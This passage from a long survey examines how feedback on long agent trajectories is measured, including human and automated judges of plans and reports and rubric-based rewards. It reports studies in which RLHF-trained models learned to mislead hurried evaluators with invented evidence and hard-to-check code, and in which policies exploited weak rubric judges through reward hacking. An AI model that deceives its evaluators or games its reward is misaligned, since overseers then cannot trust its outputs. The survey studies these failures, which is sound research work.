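If there are only two states and each step has the same chance of switching between them, a switching chance of about 4% gives $\eta = 0.85$, and 2.6% gives $\eta = 0.90$. Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 tested wafers and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. The table applies the same formula to 1,000 rated travel plans and to a question about stairs that the family's agent asks at step 5 of 60.

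| Signal surviving each step | Reach with 10,000 results | Reach with 1,000 results | Results needed for step 5 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 47 steps | 33 steps | about 38,000 |
| 0.90 | 72 steps | 50 steps | about 1,600 |

A small change in $\eta$ matters far more than a large change in the amount of data. Doubling the number of rated plans extends the reach by only four to seven steps.

In simulations with $\eta = 0.7$ and 1,000 results, a simple classifier's accuracy fell to chance about 23 steps from the end, slightly short of the predicted limit of 26. These simulations followed the theory's assumptions, so they support the formula but don't show how quickly the signal fades in real agents. Emadi didn't estimate $\eta$ in the experiments with language models, so the travel figures above are only illustrations.

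### How both proofs can be right

Emadi's explanation is that his setting breaks the coverage condition. When any step can fail, flawless trajectories become rare in the data. If the agent that produced the data gets each step right 90% of the time, only 0.18% of its sixty-step plans are flawless. A perfect agent would end every plan in the "no mistakes so far" state, about 556 times as often as this agent. $C$ therefore grows exponentially with the horizon, and Jia and colleagues' bound grows with it.

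Coverage explains only part of why the proofs are compatible. In Emadi's two-state example, later steps keep switching the process between the states, so both remain common in the data. The proofs are compatible there because they address different questions. Jia and colleagues prove a limit on the error in an agent's average total, whereas Emadi asks whether anyone can identify a particular step as good or bad. A step whose effect fades before the end is hard to identify as either, but it also makes little difference to the result.

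By his inequality with 1,000 results, a step beyond the critical horizon changes the chance of success by at most about 1.6 percentage points. Ignoring all such steps may still matter, because with $\eta = 0.85$ the early steps of a sixty-step plan could together change that chance by roughly 17 points.

The stairs are different, because choosing better restaurants won't make up for booking a hotel that the grandparent can't enter. A mistake that nothing later repairs or hides has an $\eta$ close to 1. With an $\eta$ of 0.99 and 1,000 results, the reach is over 500 steps. Whole-trip verdicts should therefore work better for training an agent to avoid lasting mistakes than for training it in many small good habits early in the work.

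### More attempts, or a checkpoint

Sampling several attempts at each request, as GRPO does, might seem to provide more signal without more requests. But attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their results is $\rho$, then $W$ attempts are worth only

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this can never exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, even 500 attempts are worth about five. When Emadi had a language model attempt school mathematics problems 16 times each, the correlation was about 0.49 and the 16 attempts were worth about 2.2. For the 1,000 travel requests with $\eta = 0.85$ and $\rho = 0.2$, unlimited attempts would extend the reach from 33 steps to about 43.

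This cap applies to lessons that should hold across requests. A developer estimating the chance of success from one point in one plan can keep improving the estimate by adding independent continuations. Making the attempts more varied lowers the correlation, but it can also make $\eta$ smaller, so the signal fades faster.

A checkpoint helps more, because if someone judges the work partway through, information about an early step has to last only until then. When the signal fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checkpoints work best. In a twenty-step simulation with three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for the other arrangements tested. The sixty-step travel plan, with 1,000 ratings and $\eta = 0.85$, needs one checkpoint at step 30. The agent could ask the family to approve the flights and the apartment before planning any outings.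 If the signal fades faster in some parts of the task, the checkpoints should be closer together there.

Whether a checkpoint helps also depends on the kind of verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, studied trajectories divided into $m$ segments, each with its own verdict. With yes-or-no verdicts, the value lost while learning contains the factor

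$$\exp\!\left(\frac{T\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step score. For sixty steps and $r_{\max} = 0.1$, this factor is about 20 with one verdict and 2.7 with three. Another term grows with the square root of $m$, so the overall improvement is from about 20 to 4.7. Shorter segments help because a long plan with a high total gets a "yes" almost every time, whether or not one step improves.

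With numerical totals, dividing the trajectory into segments made almost no difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) had already found the same contrast between binary and numerical feedback in problems small enough to list every state. A developer who can get only "we'd go again" or "we wouldn't" therefore has more reason to ask about parts of the trip than one who gets a reliable numerical rating. These results assume that each segment's value is the sum of its step values, and that the person can judge a segment without seeing the rest. The second assumption fails when a family approves a flight at a checkpoint and discovers only later that it ruins the toddler's first day.

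### Adding up steps when one failure is fatal

Scores for individual steps, whether people supply them or a model infers them, still have to be combined. If an agent completes each of 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, independently, it gets 99 steps right on average. The chance that it gets all of them right is only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Emadi argues that training on the sum of the parts' scores rewards work that is mostly correct but unusable. Suppose one itinerary scores 9 out of 10 on each of four days and 2 on the fifth, when the family misses its flight home. A second itinerary scores 7 on all five days. The sums are 38 and 35, so the plan with the missed flight wins. Multiplying the scores as fractions of 10 gives 0.13 and 0.17, so the second plan wins. Zhou and colleagues add up daily scores in their travel planner, so the planner needs separate penalties for broken constraints.

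A product over steps is harder to learn from than a sum. At 95% accuracy per step over 100 steps, the product's learning signal is about 0.6% as strong as the sum's. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and gradually shifting weight to the product as the agent improves.

He also checked 50 mathematics solutions written by a language model. In eight of them, the automatic checker approved at least 80% of the steps although the final answer was wrong. In six of those eight, it approved every step, because it checked only whether the numbers were consistent and missed mistakes in setting up the problem. Multiplying the scores would also have given those six full marks, so they are evidence of a weak checker more than of a problem with adding the scores.

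Learning from final results can fail most badly when every step must succeed. Ren and Xie proved that the number of trajectories required can grow as $2^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, even when the data cover every individual choice well. Their worst case works like a combination lock with two-way switches. Almost every attempt fails, and the learner can't tell from a failure which switch was wrong. With 20 switches, their bound implies that the learner needs at least 262,000 attempts to get reasonably close to the best performance. A trained agent that already gets most steps right is in a much better position, because many of its attempts succeed.

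Missing the flight home or booking a hotel the grandparent can't enter can ruin a holiday, while a dull lunch only makes it slightly worse. Hard constraints therefore affect the holiday's overall quality like factors in a product, and soft preferences more like terms in a sum.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related reason why training on final results works in mathematics. It shows that a model trained only to give correct final verdicts on solutions must pick up information about the steps if the steps largely determine the outcome. If the steps and the outcome are only loosely connected, the model can give correct verdicts without that information. In a family holiday, a single café stop is only very loosely connected to the success of the trip.

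### Verdicts that lean on the worst moment or the ending

Jia and colleagues assume that the verdict on a trajectory is a sum over its steps, and Emadi assumes that it depends only on the final state. People may not judge in either way. Ren and Xie allow some other rules, but their positive guarantee requires a known rule of a particular form, which excludes judging a trajectory by its worst moment. MTPO's formula doesn't need such a rule because it uses only choices between complete conversations, but that doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed to learn.

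*Alignment in Time* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) draws on psychological evidence that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. In a 1993 experiment the paper cites, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, people did the same and then spent another half minute in slightly warmer but still unpleasant water. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain. Another 1993 study, by Fredrickson and Kahneman, found that the length of an experience had little effect on how people rated it afterwards.

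Drawing on psychology, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) similarly predicts that the beginning and end of a conversation will affect people's ratings of a chatbot more than the middle, and that the end will affect them most when people rate the conversation immediately.

This evidence applies more directly to a family looking back on a trip or a long session with an agent than to someone reading an itinerary. The reader isn't living through the trip and can turn back to the third day. Enduring cold water is also a much simpler experience than a holiday.

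Shi and DiFranzo's own proposal, APEMO, monitors an agent's work for signs of trouble, such as repetition, and shifts computing effort towards repairing the worst moments and the ending. In eight-turn tests with small language models, it scored higher than the alternatives on the researchers' automatic measures, but no people rated the results. The formula for overall quality also rewards the best moment and the last two turns, although the system is meant to repair the worst moment. The tests therefore provide no evidence that people judge agents' work by its peaks and endings.

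If families do judge trips this way, a model that assumes a sum will give the days the wrong weights. Suppose a family's rating is the average of its worst day and its last day, and each of the five days is equally likely to be the worst. The best-fitting sum gives the last day a weight of roughly 0.6 and each other day 0.1. An agent trained on it would save the best dinner for the final night. It would also have little incentive to fix a miserable third day, although each point of improvement there would raise the family's rating by half a point as long as it remained the worst day.

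## Whether people and automated judges can tell which long output is better

A family comparing two itineraries can honestly prefer the one that leads to a worse trip. Training on comparisons, step ratings or rubrics works only if a person or an automated judge can recognise a better output by reading it. Training on results doesn't require this, because it is based on what the output led to. Researchers can test how well people judge plans by asking them to pick one and then measuring which plan helps more.

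### Choosing a plan, then using it

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, ran such a test with an interface called Planorama. They used 300 questions that take several steps to answer. Some were math word problems, and the others were trivia, such as naming the country that invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. For each question, language models wrote two plans that listed the steps to take without giving any answers.

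For each question, the 126 participants read two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. The interface then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes and could use a calculator for the mathematics questions and a Wikipedia search for the trivia questions. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

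Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would already know the answer the second time. A plan might therefore look good only because more capable people happened to get it. To separate a plan's quality from its users' skill, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each person $j$ has a skill $\theta_j$, and each combination $i$ of a question and a plan has a difficulty $\beta_i$. In simplified form, the chance of getting the answer right on the first try is

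$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big),$$

where $\gamma_i$ sets how much skill matters. With $\gamma_i = 1$, a person of skill 1 succeeds 73% of the time when the difficulty is 0 and 62% of the time when it is 0.5. A similar formula covers speed, using correct answers only. Both plans are for the same question, so the one with the lower difficulty is the more helpful.

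The table shows how often different ways of choosing picked out the more helpful plan.

| Way of choosing | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help users more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o agent, by which plan it used more successfully | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. With about 150 questions of each kind, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the users' results are consistent with guessing.

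The reward models were better at predicting which plans people liked than which plans helped. They agreed with the users' preference on 53% to 67% of questions, and GPT-4o agreed on 67% to 69%. The reward models did worse than chance, at 35% to 43%, in predicting which plan would work better for the GPT-4o agent. A planner trained on the reward models' scores would probably learn to write plans that people pick, whether or not those plans help.

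The random assignment made it possible to check whether each person picks the plan that suits them, which a majority vote could hide. People often had to use the plan they had rejected, and they were generally about as accurate and as fast with it as people using the plan they had chosen.

### What people overlooked

Balepur and colleagues measured five surface features of the plans, including the number of steps and how many words a plan shared with the question. These features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37% to 58% of the variation in the models' preferences, but at most 5% of the variation in helpfulness. Users liked short plans, and in trivia, plans with fewer steps did help more. In mathematics, no feature predicted helpfulness.

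The researchers then read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. For the Auckland Aces question, people liked a plan to find the answer with a single search. When one user tried that search, it led to an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer.

In one mathematics question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. Participants had to find her average number of three-pointers per game. Most people chose the plan that works with season totals and divides at the end. Only 30% of those who used it answered correctly on the first try, while everyone who used the other plan, which divides first, got it right. Both methods are valid, but dividing first keeps the numbers smaller.

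The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by people and the GPT-4o agent to follow the least helpful plans, and most failed in this way, with a correct step carried out badly. A travel plan can fail in the same way. A twelve-minute change of trains may be possible according to the timetable, but a family with a pushchair and a slow walker will probably miss the second train.

Balepur and colleagues' conclusion that the assumption behind preference training "completely fails" for their plans is stronger than the evidence supports. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the labels for which plan was more helpful must sometimes be wrong. If 75% of the labels were right, someone who always spotted the better plan would agree with 75% of them, and someone who spotted it 60% of the time would agree with only 55%. People may therefore have had a weak ability to choose the better plan that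 didn't show up in the agreement figures. But the comparison between chosen and rejected plans, which doesn't depend on these labels, showed no clear benefit from getting the plan one wanted.

The two plans for each question were also fairly alike. Both came from a language model released by 2024, and the researchers had checked them for quality. A family choosing between a careful itinerary and a sloppy one would have an easier task. But a five-day itinerary may be harder to judge than a plan for a three-minute question, which takes seconds to read and has far fewer steps that could go wrong unexpectedly. Planorama also tested only questions with right answers, so it doesn't show whether people can tell which of two holidays they would enjoy more.

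### Training on the verdicts of hurried evaluators

Random mistakes in people's judgments would mostly slow preference training down. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more harmful, because a model can learn the pattern. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old.

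One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, each with a different reward model that predicted people's approval. One reward model was based on votes for ordinary chatbot replies and the other on judgments of similar arguments. Another model wrote programs. In a pilot study, the researchers had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded this model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

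Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made evaluators approve their outputs more often. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted the model's output on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

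| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes on chatbot replies | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the second reading experiment, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two answers.

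The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote harder-to-read code with fewer of the obvious bugs that people look for first. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas a wrong program from before training typically failed the first. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort on their part doesn't explain these results.

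The programming experiment's result follows partly from its design, since the researchers copied the evaluators' shortcut and used it as the reward. But the copy was realistic, as its verdicts matched the evaluators' almost as closely (a correlation of 0.59) as the evaluators' matched one another's (0.63). The chatbot votes had the same effect, although nobody had designed them to have a particular weakness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

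The time limits matter too. Groups of people with unlimited time produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so patient readers can evidently do much better. In the RLHS shopping study, by contrast, more time wouldn't have helped shoppers spot the assistant's false claims, because they couldn't see the products' features. A parent comparing itineraries late in the evening is in a hurry and also can't tell from the page how steep the walk to the hotel is.

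### How often experts agree

Even experts with more time often disagree about which of two long outputs is better. Travel experts in *TripScore* and the report readers recruited by Lv and colleagues agreed only about 70% of the time. Three newer benchmarks add to this evidence. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three annotators who held or were studying for doctorates rank research reports on the same topic. For *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals. For Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues asked two annotators to choose between agents' trajectories.

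| What the experts compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Travel plans (*TripScore*) | 71.7% |
| Pairs of research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% |
| Rankings of two to four research reports, before discussion | 63% |
| The same rankings, after discussion | about 85% |
| Research proposals, all first scores | 53% |
| Research proposals, confident and clear preferences only | 77% |
| Agents' planning trajectories | about 86% |

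The last figure is a conversion from Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

Here $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.5 for a choice between two options. Wang and colleagues report $\kappa = 0.71$ on 80 planning pairs, which gives $a \approx 0.86$. Their annotators used a rubric that lists specific faults, and automated checks had already removed ambiguous pairs. The high agreement therefore shows that people can apply the same rules to fairly clear cases, which is easier than agreeing on which of two arbitrary plans is better.

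The rate at which experts agree doesn't show why they disagree. The earlier estimate that each of Lv and colleagues' experts is right about 83% of the time assumes that one report is truly better. Suppose instead that the better report depends on the reader. If 83% of experts care most about depth and 17% about brevity, and all of them correctly pick the report that suits them, two experts will still agree about 72% of the time. Asking more experts helps if one report is better for everyone, because the majority is more likely to be right than any one expert. If tastes differ, it only shows that more experts prefer depth.

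Discussion can help distinguish these cases, since pointing out an oversight is easier than changing someone's taste. Agreement among Liu and colleagues' annotators rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion, which suggests that they had missed things. However, the higher figure comes from the same people who had just talked to each other, and some may have given way without being convinced.

*TASTE* used a stricter test. Two pairs of researchers separately discussed the same proposals, and Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's judgments with those of the other pair. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them. It rose only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. With about 70 comparisons at each stage, that rise could easily be chance. The paper's headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all judgments before the discussions with only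 the strongly confident ones after them. Agreement was about 80% when the confident researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

The recorded discussions give more direct evidence of why the researchers disagreed. A language model sorted the disagreements by cause. About a third came from misunderstanding the proposal or not knowing the field well enough. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, a difference in judgment that rereading wouldn't resolve.

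A further 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models. In these cases at least one researcher was probably wrong, but neither could prove it from the text. The rest had other causes, including uncertainty about how closely a proposal had to answer its original question.

Haste may have added to the misreadings. The schedule in *TASTE* allowed researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

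### Automated judges of agents' work

Plan-RewardBench tests whether automated judges can pick the better of two trajectories for the same request. It has 1,171 pairs in four groups, which cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and recognising when the available tools are not useful.

About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered attempts by various models. The researchers deliberately added faults to the rest, such as a dropped constraint, a wrong budget figure or a plan that ignores an update from the user. Many of these are small edits to good trajectories, so a judge can't spot the worse one by its length or layout. Three language models scored every trajectory from 1 to 5, and a further review dealt with conflicting scores. Wang and colleagues paired high scorers with lower ones and kept a pair only if another automated check confirmed the order.

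The table shows how often four of the judges picked the trajectory labelled as better. The 70B reward model scores each trajectory separately, while the others read both and choose one.

| Judge | Easy plans, one request | Hard plans, several requests | Safety refusals | Average of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 84.6% | 68.8% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 79.9% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
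| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.1% | 47.5% | 78.4% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 45.8% | 84.8% | 68.5% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of the judges tested, at 69.96%, but was only slightly better than chance on safety refusals. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than chance on the hard plans. With only 73 pairs of hard plans, the standard error is about six points, but the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus is too large to dismiss. GPT-5 may have missed faults in the plans, or it may have disagreed with the panel of models that supplied the labels. The annotators' agreement with each other doesn't show which explanation is right.

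Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The judges that read both trajectories at once declined most steeply, probably because they had twice as much text to handle. There must be little evidence for the steepest part of the fall, since the longest single trajectory in the benchmark's statistics has fewer than 30,000 tokens and the average in every category is below 7,000. Still, an average *AgencyBench* scenario has a million tokens, about thirty times the length at which these judges struggled, so we can't assume they would work on it.

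When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often favoured the agent that completed the original plan. If a family cut its trip budget from 3,000 to 2,500 euros after the agent had found a hotel, such a judge might reward the agent for booking that hotel anyway. Judges also tended to favour agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that simply answered. Training on those verdicts would teach an agent to run pointless searches to look thorough.

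Other errors involved safety and recovery. Judges gave agents credit for retrying a failed call unchanged, although it was bound to fail again. When two agents declined a harmful request, judges preferred the one that declined because it lacked the tools over the one that declined because the request was harmful. They also often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long run of useful work.

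### Automated judges of research reports

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, judges seem to do much better. The benchmark contains 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question. The reports in a set are similar in length, so a judge can't succeed by picking the longest. The table gives results for three language models and the best of the conventional reward models, which output only a score.

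| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | All three in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% | 17% |

These numbers mostly measure agreement with other language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against detailed criteria from two existing benchmarks, and those scores determined the order. Liu and colleagues kept sets with a consistent order, and human annotators removed cases where they completely disagreed with it. GPT-4.1 also helped with some of the early scoring, which may have improved its results.

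Judges do much worse when people supply the labels. Without a rubric, GPT-5 matched the labels from Lv and colleagues' experts only 60.3% of the time, although those pairs may have been harder. A score of 80% or 90% on *DeepResearch RewardBench* therefore doesn't show that a judge would pick the report a reader prefers that often.

The benchmark gives stronger evidence that language models judge reports more accurately by comparing them than by scoring each one separately. Separate scoring lowered their accuracy on pairs by about 25 points on average. Qwen3-235B dropped from 81.3% to 52.5% and DeepSeek-V3 from 80.0% to 50.6%. The models gave most reports a score of 80 or 85, so many pairs tied. This is a serious problem for GRPO, which gets no training signal from tied scores. But when judges compared reports directly, changing the order of the reports shifted their accuracy by up to seven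 points.

Liu and colleagues also read 52 wrong verdicts, some of which were plain mistakes. One judge confused a Chinese unit of 100 million with a billion, so it dismissed a report on Chinese box-office records as fabricated. The report's figure was correct, and the rival report contained the same one. Another judge favoured a report with no references because it included precise numbers, even though the judge noted that the citations might not be real.

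But in 33 of the 52 cases, the judge relied on qualities that the official criteria didn't reward. One question asked how reinforcement learning for small language models compares with distillation, which means training them to imitate a larger model. The criteria gave most weight to explaining why distillation works better, but all three judges preferred a report that cited newer research and concrete results. The researchers count this as an error, but the judges apparently hadn't seen the criteria, and plenty of readers would make the same choice. A separate problem is that judges given the criteria can still misapply them.

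### Predicting experts, or predicting results

Research proposals, like travel plans, are judged before anyone has carried them out. *TASTE* contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher confidently scored one proposal much higher than the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5's lead over chance is small relative to the uncertainty, since 92 pairs give a standard error of about five percentage points and many pairs share a proposal with another pair.

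More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60% when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

The models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question improved accuracy by 17 points, but this result comes from only 18 pairs.

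Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, scored research choices by their results and found evidence against the view that models have poor research judgment. In this benchmark, a model works on an open-ended problem in AI research. It designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

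The two benchmarks don't contradict each other. A model in *TasteVal* can recover from a bad first idea because it sees what happened, while a model in *TASTE* has to judge from the text alone. The benchmarks also use different research problems, so the results don't show that the safety researchers preferred the wrong proposals. They do show that a model that fails to predict experts' preferences may still be able to choose work that succeeds.

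Developers could learn more from disagreements if they also asked evaluators for their reasons. If one adult rejects an itinerary because the change of trains looks too tight, the developer can check how often travellers miss that connection. If the grandparent rejects it because they dislike museums, there is no such fact to check, and averaging their verdict with those of people who love museums would make the reward model less accurate for both.

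## Whether written criteria hold up under training

Automated judges make mistakes about long outputs, and training rewards a model for exploiting those mistakes. For example, a judge scoring an itinerary against a rubric might miss a false claim. A training run involves scoring many thousands of attempts, so any wording that earns undeserved credit becomes more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that written criteria leave a model fewer loopholes than a single overall score does, but other experiments from 2026 suggest that many remain.

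A rubric can fail in three ways. Suppose the family's rubric requires every hotel to have step-free access. The judge may give a plan credit for this just because it contains the word "accessible". The rubric may also omit a criterion, such as a limit on waits between trains. Even if the judge is accurate and the rubric is complete, a plan could make up for a hotel without step-free access by meeting several easy criteria, such as naming a pharmacy near each stop.

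### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o mini judged the answers in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did in others. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

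Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria, but by the end most of the new credits were mistakes. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge much as the 7-billion-parameter model did.

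The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Judges passed multi-part criteria when the answer met only some of the parts, treated implied points as stated, and accepted a related point in place of the specific one required. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

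### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare medical answers from the original model with those from the model trained with the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

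The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, since they didn't train on a rubric with more penalties. They also ran each configuration only once, and no people took part in the comparisons.

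A language model can also miss what matters most when it writes a rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. The table shows how often four models picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Expert's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
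| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

For all seven models tested, experts' rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 points. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Still, the models' difficulty was clearly in choosing criteria. Gemini 3 Flash did better with two random criteria from an expert's rubric (75.4%) than with its own full rubric (58.0%). Generating more rubrics per request didn't help.

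Five methods that use language models to write rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the experts' lists, though some may have been reasonable additions.

The models often missed rules that the request only implied. One user wanted code that would convert every possible SQL query into another format. The expert's rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric checked for particular programming tools. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The expert's rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the model's rewarded a calculation based on a guess. A travel assistant trained on rubrics like these would learn to plan the trip without asking about the stairs. In a similar example from the experts' guidelines, a request for a walking tour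 for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

Even with the experts' rubrics, the judges were wrong about 15% of the time. In one case, the judge noticed that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

### When easy criteria make up for a serious failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured two scores on HealthBench. "Coverage" uses the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. "Appropriateness" uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

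When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion required that advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text.

Under a weighted sum, the credit for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet, even though deciding how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning and reminding someone to drink water takes almost none. To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

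Splitting the rubric criterion "the hotel has a lift and a level entrance" into two makes each part easier to judge, but it also lets a plan earn half the credit for a hotel that the grandparent can't enter.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat answers into five groups, including factual reliability and communication style. As the total score rose during training, the score for communication style stopped improving, and scores on the criteria about conciseness fell steadily. The model was adding redundant or irrelevant material to meet more of the other criteria.

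The harm depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A language model assigned all of these scores. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing, but in science DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in about 90%. Judging without a rubric is therefore not a neutral standard either.

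### Whether quality can be itemised

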